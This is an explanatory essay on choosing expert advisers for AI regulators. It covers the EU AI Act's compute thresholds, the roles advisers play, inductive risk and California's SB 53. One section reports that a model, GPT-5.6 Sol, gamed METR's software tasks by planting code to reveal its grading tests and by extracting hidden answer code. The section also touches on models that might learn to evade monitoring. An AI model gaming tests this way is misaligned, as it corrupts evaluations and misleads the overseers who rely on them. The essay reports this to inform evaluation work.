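# Which experts should advise regulators on AI safety policy

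## What an AI regulator has to decide, and who could advise on it

A regulator of artificial intelligence (AI) is a public body that writes, applies or enforces rules on AI. It may be an agency, a ministry, or the European Commission when it acts under the European Union's AI Act. Its decisions combine facts about the technology with questions of law, cost and political judgement. The regulator makes these decisions itself, but no profession covers all the subjects involved, so it takes advice from AI researchers, lawyers, specialists in fields such as biology and computer security, company staff, and people the technology or the rules will affect.

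Before choosing advisers, a regulator has to work out which questions the decision involves. Many regulatory questions that look technical combine several questions, and an expert on one may have no special knowledge of the next. The EU's threshold for "systemic risk" is an example. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it.

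### The 10^25 threshold

A general-purpose AI model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. Developers train the model by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. "Training compute" is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes. Each step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The figure 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

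*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates total training compute by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of the training run, and the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at close to 10^15 operations a second, and training runs typically reach 20% to 60% of the peak. At 40%, ten thousand such chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, took roughly 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold.

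The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also set a lower threshold. A model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of models above this threshold must give documentation to the authorities and their own business customers, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data.

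*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists four additional duties for a provider whose model crosses 10^25. The provider must run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do, including attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The duties date from August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a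 provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. It determines who has to prove what, which matters for choosing advisers. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, which can mean before training starts. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, isn't among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue in the meantime. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have already dealt with the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts according to BusinessToday's *EU's AI Act goes live*. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation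 of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the legal text, include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set.

Lawmakers expected the figure to change. In the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, they called it an "initial threshold" and told the AI Office to consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts about adjusting it. The figure is still 10^25 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026.

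### Splitting the question

An AI researcher could answer part of the question of whether 10^25 is the right threshold. Erben and colleagues looked at similar questions, such as which models a threshold should capture and when to update it, and concluded that such questions are "difficult to answer from a purely scientific perspective".

That part is how well training compute predicts what a model can do. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next word or word-fragment, which is what developers optimise in the main phase of training. Compute also predicts average performance over many tasks, though more weakly. It doesn't reliably predict performance on any one task, which may be what a regulator is worried about. The link between training compute and ability has also weakened, because developers now get more of their gains from work after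 the main training phase (about 20% of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model) and from letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. Better algorithms also lower the compute needed for any given level of ability. Erben and colleagues still thought compute was the best measure available before a model's release, because a developer can estimate it in advance and an outsider can check it without seeing trade secrets.

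Knowing what a model can do isn't enough to predict what harm will follow. A high score on a biology exam is weak evidence about whether the model would help an amateur grow a pathogen. Judging that takes someone who has worked with pathogens in a laboratory, just as judging the risk of cyberattacks takes a security specialist. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend testing in tiers and reserving expensive safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or that providers intend for high-risk uses. Other harms have little to do with peak ability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, from the same collection of expert studies, deals with harms such as bias, which become systemic because very many people use a model. A training-compute threshold detects these harms poorly, and virologists and chip experts have little to add about them.

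Regulators also need legal advice. Andrš argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (September 2026) that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. Whether it does depends on what "placing on the market" means, not on how models work. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final answer; the Commission's guidelines don't bind providers. Lawyers also draft the definitions on which the count of operations depends, and they have to say what the AI Office could prove in a dispute over an inadequate evaluation. That is difficult at present because the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

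Economists can estimate what the duties cost and who pays. A compute threshold is attractive here because compute tracks spending, so the duties fall on the richest developers. How long that remains true depends on how many models cross the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has projected how many models will pass each level of compute, which would be useful to both economists and the AI Office's planners. Nobody outside the office can say how many models its staff can examine properly.

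The remaining question is how much risk is acceptable, and for whose benefit. No credential makes someone better qualified to decide this, and in a democracy the decision belongs to elected officials and the public they answer to.

| Part of the decision | Who could answer it | What their answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How well does training compute predict what a model can do? | AI researchers | Whether those abilities lead to harm |
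| Which harms could follow, and how likely are they? | Biology and security specialists; for harms from wide use, social scientists and the people affected | How much harm is tolerable |
| Is the line lawful, and can the Commission enforce it? | Lawyers | Whether the line is in a sensible place |
| What does it cost, and who pays? | Economists | Whether the added safety is worth the money |
| How many models can the AI Office examine properly? | The AI Office's own staff | Whether the office should be bigger |
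| How much risk is acceptable? | Elected officials and the public | All the factual questions above |

The rows can support opposite changes to the threshold. Erben and colleagues point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it over time, since a smaller training run can then produce the same ability. There is reason to raise it if society has learned to cope with a given ability, or if the regulator has few staff. They recommend 10^26 because the present threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that likely pose no systemic risk. The recommendation is reasonable, but compute specialists can vouch for only part of it. Whether an older model is harmless is a question for the second row, and how many models are "too many" depends on the size of the AI Office and on how much risk lawmakers will accept.

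Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed a way to combine scores from several standard tests into one measure of capability. They left the enforcement authority to set the cut-off on legal, policy and risk grounds. Advice in this form lets an official see which part is science and which is a policy judgment, while an official given a single number like 10^26 has to separate the two first.

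### Experts, stakeholders and representatives

Regulators often put everyone they consult on one list, which hides why each person is there. Experts are there for what they know or can do, and another competent person should be able to give an equally good answer. Stakeholders are there because the decision will affect them. Representatives speak for other people and answer to them, as members of parliament, delegates of national governments and elected trade union officers do.

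The Commission consulted technical experts, the public and member states separately when it wrote its 2025 guidelines. It took technical input from a pool of 15 outside experts that the Joint Research Centre had set up. It ran a month-long public consultation, open to both companies and campaigners. It also showed a draft to the member states through the European AI Board, which represents their governments.

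One person can have more than one of these roles. An engineer at an AI company, for example, is an expert on training runs and also has a stake in the threshold. Her account of how training works may be the best available, but her view that the threshold is too low needs a different sort of scrutiny because of that stake. It is also a mistake to treat experts as if they could consent to a risk on the public's behalf, because even if they estimate its probability correctly, nobody elected them to decide whether to accept it.

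A technical footnote in the guidelines shows how easily factual questions and policy choices get mixed. After the consultation, the Commission changed its proposed lower threshold to 10^23. It dropped several models below that figure from its earlier list of reference models because academics and non-profits had built them purely for research, which made them unrepresentative of the models that *should* be in scope. An expert can find out who trained those models and with how much compute, but deciding which models should be in scope is a policy choice.

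### Two kinds of expertise

"Expert" is too broad a category. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), by the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory from interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as training a large AI model or designing an evaluation that other researchers rely on. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk competently with people who do that work without being able to do it oneself. It comes from long periods of talking with people in the field, and reading the papers isn't enough to acquire it. Collins had spent decades among the physicists who look for gravitational waves. In a later experiment, he and a physicist from the field answered the same technical questions, and most of the specialists who compared the answers couldn't tell which were his.

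A regulator needs both contributory and interactional expertise, for different jobs. An adviser on whether a company's evaluation understates what its model can do should have built evaluations and seen them fail. Someone chairing a meeting between that adviser, a virologist and a lawyer needs enough interactional expertise in all three fields to notice when one of them has misunderstood another. Hardly anyone has contributory expertise in even two of those fields. The regulator's own staff also need interactional expertise, or they won't recognise an evasive answer.

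Contributory expertise in one field brings prestige in others, even though the expertise itself doesn't transfer. Someone who has trained one of the world's most capable models has no special expertise in whether terrorists could culture a virus, or in EU administrative law. Officials who invite a famous AI scientist to speak about "AI risk" in general are likely to hear equally confident opinions on all six rows of the table.

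Both kinds also go out of date quickly in AI. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. They also say that much of their guidance rests on limited data and informal talks with company employees, because most developers of the new reasoning models had not shared detailed accounts of their training methods. So even specialists outside the companies depend partly on what insiders choose to tell them about the newest methods.

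### Four roles for an adviser

Advisers with the same expertise can use it in different ways. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr., an American scholar of science policy, described four roles they can play.

The pure scientist publishes findings and has no dealings with the people who decide. Epoch AI's count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP comes close to this kind of work, although it was plainly written with policy readers in mind. Epoch's staff went through recent releases from the companies with enough hardware to train such models, then searched public test results for other models that scored as well as ones known to be above that threshold.

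A science arbiter answers factual questions that the decision-maker asks, such as how a provider should estimate its training compute. Erben and colleagues gave an answer to that question that other specialists can check. They described two methods, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design, and cited earlier work in which the two differed by at most a factor of two.

An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, is an example of this advocacy. It supports compute as an imperfect measure for now and asks the Commission to add an alternative based on capabilities. A campaigner who wants the compute threshold cut to 10^24 has the same role. This role is respectable as long as everyone can see that it is advocacy.

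The honest broker sets out the policy options and the consequences of each without arguing for one. For the threshold, a broker might describe four options: keep it at 10^25 and hire more evaluators, raise it to 10^26, tie it to the largest known training run, or replace it with a measure of capability. The broker would explain how many models each option covers, which dangerous ones it might miss, and who bears the cost.

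Pielke worried most about advisers who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science, which he called stealth issue advocacy. Advisers can do this without meaning to. *Training Compute Thresholds* acts as an arbiter on measurement, as a broker when it lays out two ways of updating the threshold, and as an advocate when it recommends 10^26. It helps that the paper marks off its suggestions in coloured boxes, but a minister who reads only a one-line summary will see the 10^26 figure without seeing that the paper has shifted to advocacy.

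A regulator should want an arbiter when people agree on the goal and the facts can be established, as with counting operations. A broker is safer when people disagree about what matters, because an arbiter's answer will then depend on somebody's unstated preference. Pielke thought brokering was easier for a committee of people with different views than for one person. That seems right, since any individual's list of options will tend to leave out those he or she finds silly.

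### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have long argued that even a careful arbiter cannot keep values out altogether, though Pielke's roles can suggest otherwise. Richard Rudner made this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that people rightly demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis is called inductive risk.

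Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose evaluators conclude there is a 10% probability that a new model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, and the regulator has to decide whether to impose the extra duties. Leaving them off a dangerous model is a miss, and imposing them on a harmless one is a false alarm. Assume that a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and that correct decisions cause no loss.

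If an official thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, leaving the duties off has an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2.0. Imposing them has an expected loss of 0.90 × 1 = 0.9, so the right advice is to impose them.

Suppose an official thinks a miss is only 5 times as bad. The expected loss from leaving the duties off is then 0.10 × 5 = 0.5. The expected loss from imposing them is still 0.9, so the right advice is to leave them off.

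If a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the duties are worth imposing once the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + R). That threshold is about 4.8% when R is 20 and about 16.7% when R is 5, so a 10% probability of danger justifies the duties in the first case but not in the second. An adviser who answers "is this model dangerous?" with yes or no has therefore assumed a value of R, probably without noticing.

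The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 involves the same trade-off, since the lower threshold produces more false alarms and the higher one more misses. But the two errors interact. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the AI Office can examine only about that many and the law covers several times more, each false alarm takes attention away from a model that may be dangerous, so a lower threshold could also cause misses. How often that would happen is an empirical question about the office's capacity, and the answer would change the case for either number.

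One objection is that scientists should report the 10% and let officials supply R, rather than say yes or no themselves. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, defended this view in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). It's attractive because it leaves the value judgement to people whom voters can remove.

Rudner had already given an answer in 1953. Reporting that the probability is 10% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 10%, and that hypothesis also rests on incomplete evidence. Suppose the evaluators have a rough first estimate of 10% and suspect that more testing might lower it to 3%. If R is 20, the threshold is 4.8%, so the lower estimate would change the decision, and another month of tests may well be worth paying for. If R is 5, the threshold is 16.7%, and the decision is the same at either estimate. So whoever decides when to stop testing and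 report a number is already relying on some view of how serious different errors would be.

Jeffrey could reply that holding a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a claim about it. Logically he may be right, but that doesn't help a regulator much in practice, because experts have to make judgements well before anyone writes down a probability. Heather Douglas made this point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her cases was the study of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, where pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of liver tissue. They risked overstating the danger if they called the doubtful ones tumours, and missing it if they called them normal.

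The compute advice contains choices of this kind. When different tasks share a chip and run in different numerical formats, they can't be separated in the logs. Erben and colleagues recommend counting everything as if it ran in the smallest format, for which the chip's peak speed is highest. They accept that this may overstate the total but say it suits a risk-based purpose. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, they would count only the largest, giving a total of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. They choose this rule because it's practical, and concede that a developer could use it to hide compute. Both choices are defensible, but the first can lead to more false alarms and the second to more misses. An official who saw only the final FLOP count wouldn't know that either choice had been made.

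Douglas argues that values may properly affect how much evidence an adviser demands, but may not replace evidence. Wanting a model to be safe, or to be dangerous, is therefore no reason to believe that it is.

Jeffrey's advice to report a probability still seems the better starting point for a regulator, because it brings R into the open, and R is usually the largest value judgement in the chain. But it needs two additions. Officials should tell their evaluators before testing starts roughly how they weigh a miss against a false alarm, because the amount of testing depends on it. They should also ask for a range along with the probability, and for a list of the points where the evaluators had to err on one side, saying which side they chose each time.

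## What to ask technical AI researchers, and where their knowledge stops

A regulator who wants a probability, a range and a list of the evaluators' judgement calls needs a more specific kind of adviser than an "AI researcher". That term covers at least five jobs, and someone who is excellent at one may never have done the others.

People who train models know what goes into a training run and what developers do to the model afterwards. They can tell an official whether a provider's account of its training is plausible, and whether a definition in a draft rule matches anything engineers do. They often know less about testing for danger than evaluators, who can judge whether a company's tests would have caught a dangerous ability if the model had one.

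Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. They are the people to ask whether a model behaved well in a test only because it recognised the test. Their methods can supply evidence about that, but they can't yet certify that a model has no hidden aims, and a regulator should distrust anyone who offers such a certificate.

Security engineers can estimate how hard it would be to steal a model's weights, or parameters. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Specialists in chips and data centres can work out whether a company's chips could have supplied the training compute it declares, or whether a chip could keep a hard-to-fake record of its own use. Neither group has special knowledge of whether the model is dangerous.

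### Rules that depend on missing tools

The argument for giving technical AI researchers a larger part in regulation starts with the finding that governments often required things nobody knew how to do reliably. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Position*, a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, after comparing policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the tools that existed for carrying them out.

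One gap was that no method existed for verifying whether someone was training a large model, even though both the EU and the US wanted developers to report large training runs. Erben and colleagues think an outsider can check a compute estimate, but checking a figure that a provider has declared is much easier than finding a run it hasn't disclosed. Researchers had proposed chips that count or limit their own operations. In 2026 the EU's scheme still begins with the provider's own notification, so a hardware specialist can help the AI Office check the notifications it receives but can't promise to find unreported runs.

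The AI Act requires providers to follow standardised, state-of-the-art protocols when they evaluate their models. Reuel and colleagues reported that no evaluations existed for many risks, and that researchers were unsure whether the existing ones measured what they were supposed to. Two years later, the Commission still hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models, and one of the best-known capability tests has just failed to produce a usable figure for a leading model, as the next part of this section explains.

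Protecting model weights was also difficult. A 2023 US executive order told developers to report how they protected them, but models had already leaked, and ideas such as watermarking a model to trace leaked copies weren't ready for use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's duty to protect the most capable models is in force, so European officials have to judge security measures before engineers have settled on a standard.

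Better tools won't close every gap on the list. The AI Act also asks developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to look for bias in their data. Reuel and colleagues point out that this requires a definition of fairness, and that none is generally accepted. A computer scientist can show that two definitions conflict in a particular case, but choosing between them is a decision for elected officials and the public, and belongs in the last row of the previous section's table.

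The paper also argues that regulators need technical staff to inform their priorities, turn broad duties into requirements that someone can check, and enforce those requirements. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Engineers at the US aviation regulator didn't fully understand a piece of the plane's flight-control software and classed it as low-risk, so it escaped the closer scrutiny that might have caught the fault behind two crashes. The example is a good one, but limited resources and pressure from industry also played a part, and hiring more engineers wouldn't have fixed everything.

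Few technical AI researchers go into government. Reuel and colleagues cite US graduation data in which less than 1% of new AI PhDs did so, while over 65% went to companies. Those figures come from a 2017 publication and may have changed. Some people outside computer science are also concerned about government's lack of AI expertise. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that "Government cannot govern AI if it doesn't understand AI", according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

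The paper is limited as evidence because it gives examples without counting how many legal requirements lack tools, and its authors work in the field they want governments to fund. Still, anyone can check the individual gaps, and a regulator drafting a duty should have an adviser who can point out when nobody can yet measure what it requires. A follow-up, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), has 33 authors, including specialists in chips, model internals and security, so it is a reasonable place to look for advisers.

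Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament on digital policy, argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the EU's panel should consist of people with hands-on knowledge of the most advanced models. He thought it especially needed evaluators who had uncovered models' abilities and risks while working outside the leading companies. Earlier European expert groups had contained only AI generalists, and he thought their results were mixed because the members were close to policy discussions but far from current technology. He objected to national quotas for the same reason.

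Zenner relies on his own experience of these groups and doesn't compare panels that had specialists with panels that didn't. But the panel advises on how to classify and evaluate models, and recent practical work is hard to replace for those jobs. He also wanted members in their twenties and thirties and warned against "a panel of retirees". He seems to care about whether someone still does the work. Age is a poor proxy for that, and a regulator can ask about it directly.

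### What METR found when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. The result shows what a hands-on evaluator can add that a reader of test scores can't.

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. To calculate it, METR collects software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then runs the model on them and marks each attempt as a success or failure. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to the results, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A model with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run continuously, a misreading that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6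 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against.

The curve gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, whatever b is.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would later grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. The last column below is an illustration that assumes b = 1.

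| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Implied success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 22% |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64% |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Over 87% |

The spread is so wide because the point where the curve crosses 50% depends most on the longest tasks. If the model fails them, that point is fairly clear. If an evaluator rescores those failures as successes, so few failures remain that the curve crosses 50% at task lengths the test barely covers. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

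Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That would probably reassure a regulator who saw no other figure, but the model's real ability may be higher, because a model that takes a shortcut never shows whether it could have done the task properly. The 270-hour figure alone would lead a regulator to think the model could do nearly seven weeks of skilled work, when part of that score came from finding the answers. The 71-hour figure is arguably the worst of the three, though it looks like a sensible compromise. Leaving out the cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the interval is more than five working years.

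The right scoring rule depends on what the regulator wants to know. A regulator deciding whether an agency could give the model a week's work and trust the result should count cheating as failure. None of the rows shows what the model could do for a user who had closed the loopholes. The single number also hides the cheating, which is a finding about how the model behaves and may matter more to a safety regulator than the horizon.

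METR still reached a conclusion, using scores on other tests, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI abilities. It judged that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research work, and therefore didn't believe the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the model doesn't reach even the lower "High" threshold, and METR's published conclusion doesn't confirm that claim.

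METR also found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, in case the model had learned to avoid detection. This reading is thoughtful, but it is an inference rather than a measurement, and another competent evaluator could weigh the evidence differently. METR also discloses that OpenAI had the right to review the post and could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information. It says that the review changed none of its conclusions and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

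### The case against deference

None of this shows that technical people should run AI policy. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) argued that American officials had come close to letting them do so. By his count, 22 of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. He thought such groups would miss what economists, lawyers or teachers would see. Mittelsteadt is a computer scientist himself. His essay appeared in the magazine of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University where he was then a research fellow. That affiliation may help explain why his main example is a large public spending programme, but it doesn't refute his argument.

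The example is the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, a plan to give American researchers and students shared access to computing power and data. Congress set up a task force in 2021 to study it. Mittelsteadt complains that Congress gave computer scientists a problem whose underlying question was economic, which was whether the cost of computing keeps people outside the big technology companies from doing AI research. The computer scientists produced a detailed design for the resource but hardly examined whether anyone needed it.

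Much of Mittelsteadt's criticism holds up. The U.S. Code did require the co-chairs to choose all 12 members from "technical experts in artificial intelligence or related subjects". He says only two paragraphs of the 104-page report dealt with the nature of the problem, which is harsh, because the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) opens with about three pages on the state of AI research. But he is right on his narrower point. The task force noted that private investment in AI had more than doubled in a year while the number of new AI companies had fallen, and treated this as evidence of harm from unequal access to computing. An economist would have asked what else could explain the fall.

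The report lists Julia Lane, an economist at New York University, as a full member, although Mittelsteadt writes that the Biden administration added an economist in an auxiliary role. So having one economist among 12 members didn't produce the analysis he wanted.

Congress's instructions probably better explain why the report was full of product design. Congress asked for a "roadmap and implementation plan" and listed nine things to include, among them a governance structure, security requirements and a user portal. It also asked whether the resource was advisable, and the task force answered yes. But none of the nine items required a study of what was holding researchers back.

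Mittelsteadt goes further and says market research showed that computing costs usually weren't a substantial barrier. The best test of that claim is a mid-2022 survey of more than 500 US AI researchers, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). For their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge or skill as very or extremely important, and 52% gave large amounts of compute the same rating. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy computing. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute, and the heaviest users worried most about running short.

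That supports Mittelsteadt for most researchers, though not for those who work at the largest scale. It can't show whether the cost of computing keeps people out of the field, because Gelles and colleagues surveyed only people who had already published AI papers or held AI jobs.

The government went ahead on a smaller scale in January 2024, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first six computing resources had the combined power of about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They would take about 11 weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations if they ran at 40% of peak speed and did nothing else. The pilot could therefore help an ordinary university group a good deal, but it would not give academics as much computing power as the leading companies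 have.

In September 2026 the NSF set up a permanent operations centre for NAIRR, which Government Executive (2026) describes as part of making the pilot into lasting infrastructure. Bruch (2026) puts its budget at $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The task force had wanted about $60 million a year for operations, within a total of $2.6 billion over six years. MeriTalk reports that senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR formally. The San Diego and Texas supercomputing centres will run the operations centre, and each centre's university had a member on the task force. This overlap is unsurprising in such a small field and is not evidence of wrongdoing, but advisers who design an institution may well work for the organisations best placed to run it.

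According to the NSF, the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects. This shows that researchers will use free computing, but not how many of those projects would have gone ahead without it, which was Mittelsteadt's question. The task force had rightly recommended that independent evaluators compare NAIRR's results with what would have happened without it.

### Where the two sides still disagree

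Most of the disagreement disappears when technical questions are separated from questions of value. Reuel and colleagues say that AI governance involves value-laden decisions and reject purely technical solutions to AI's harms. They don't suggest that an evaluator should decide what a safety duty is worth to the public. Mittelsteadt accepts that most governance bodies have too little technical capacity, and nothing in his essay suggests that an economist should decide how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

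Mittelsteadt differs with Reuel and colleagues over who should be involved at the start of the process. Reuel and colleagues want technical experts to help guide policy priorities. That is technical work if it means telling officials what models can do and how fast they are improving. But Mittelsteadt is right that technical training gives nobody special authority to decide that biological weapons deserve more attention than biased hiring software. His remedy of mixed membership only partly solves the problem. The NAIRR case suggests that economists should be involved when officials write the question, since those who join afterwards have to work within headings that others chose.

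Zenner's rule that more specialised is better needs a similar limit. It suits the EU panel members who will check evaluations. But the panel also has to warn of systemic risks, and on those a specialist in advanced models may have to defer to a virologist or a social scientist.

### Signs that an adviser has left the field or fallen behind

Technical advisers seldom say when they have gone beyond their expertise, but an official can often tell because they shift from what a model did to what people will do with it. An evaluator who reports that a model found a software flaw in three out of ten attempts is describing her own work. If she adds that criminals will soon be emptying bank accounts, she is predicting how criminals and banks will behave. It helps to ask what she would measure to find out whether she was wrong. If the answer is a crime rate, a price or a court ruling, that part of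 the question needs a different adviser.

Another warning sign is a researcher who is equally certain about training methods, job losses and constitutional law, since people who know a subject well are usually surer of some parts than others. Regulators also need to judge separately any predictions of when a new ability will arrive, because a researcher who is good at building models may not be good at forecasting their progress.

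Officials can use the METR case to test anyone who offers a single score. They can ask which version of the model was tested and when, how wide the interval is, and what the score would have been under another defensible scoring rule. Someone who has done this work can usually answer at once or explain why nobody knows, while someone who has read only the headline figure will struggle.

Asking what an adviser has built or tested is more reliable than going by how others describe them. Mittelsteadt, for example, calls the witnesses at a May 2023 Senate hearing "a trio of computer scientists", although Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and Christina Montgomery of IBM is a lawyer.

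An official can check whether an adviser is current by asking which models they have personally worked with in the past six months and what they have changed their mind about in the past year. Old findings also tend to circulate without their dates. Around the time it published its survey, CSET told policymakers that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing. That may have been a fair reading then, but a compute threshold set in 2026 should not be based on it without newer data.

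Advisers outside the companies should also separate what they have seen from what a developer has told them. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol itself and could read the model's raw reasoning, but it relied partly on OpenAI for the other test scores and for reports of incidents inside the company. METR disclosed this, so officials can decide how much to rely on each part of the evidence.

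## What to ask lawyers and legal scholars

Once officials know how far to trust METR's figures, they need lawyers to turn them into legal duties for companies. Lawyers define what a rule covers, find the legal power to make it, foresee how a company might challenge it in court, and word each duty so that a regulator can prove a breach and act on it.

All four appear in SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models. The law grew out of an expert report and took its final form in September 2025.

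### How SB 53 defines its subject

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI legislation, contains four definitions that build on one another. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks, which is close to what the EU calls a general-purpose AI model. A frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. A frontier developer is a company or person that has trained a frontier model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

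Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments.

Small differences in wording can change which models a law covers. The EU counts only floating-point operations, while California also counts integer operations, so a developer can't escape California's threshold by training in integer formats. California also counts the computation a developer uses to change a model after its original training. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations in the main training phase and another 1.7 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which trains the model further by rewarding good answers. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold of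 10^26, but the model would fall below the threshold if the law counted only the main phase.

A harder case is a start-up that takes an openly available model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and spends 10^23 more adapting it. The adapted model is arguably a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the start-up itself used only about a two-thousandth of the total. The better reading is probably that the start-up has no duties, but settling the question takes legal interpretation as well as the numbers a chip specialist could supply.

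### What happens when a threshold moves

California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a cluster of chips that reaches the EU threshold in 29 days would need 290 days to reach California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two thresholds.

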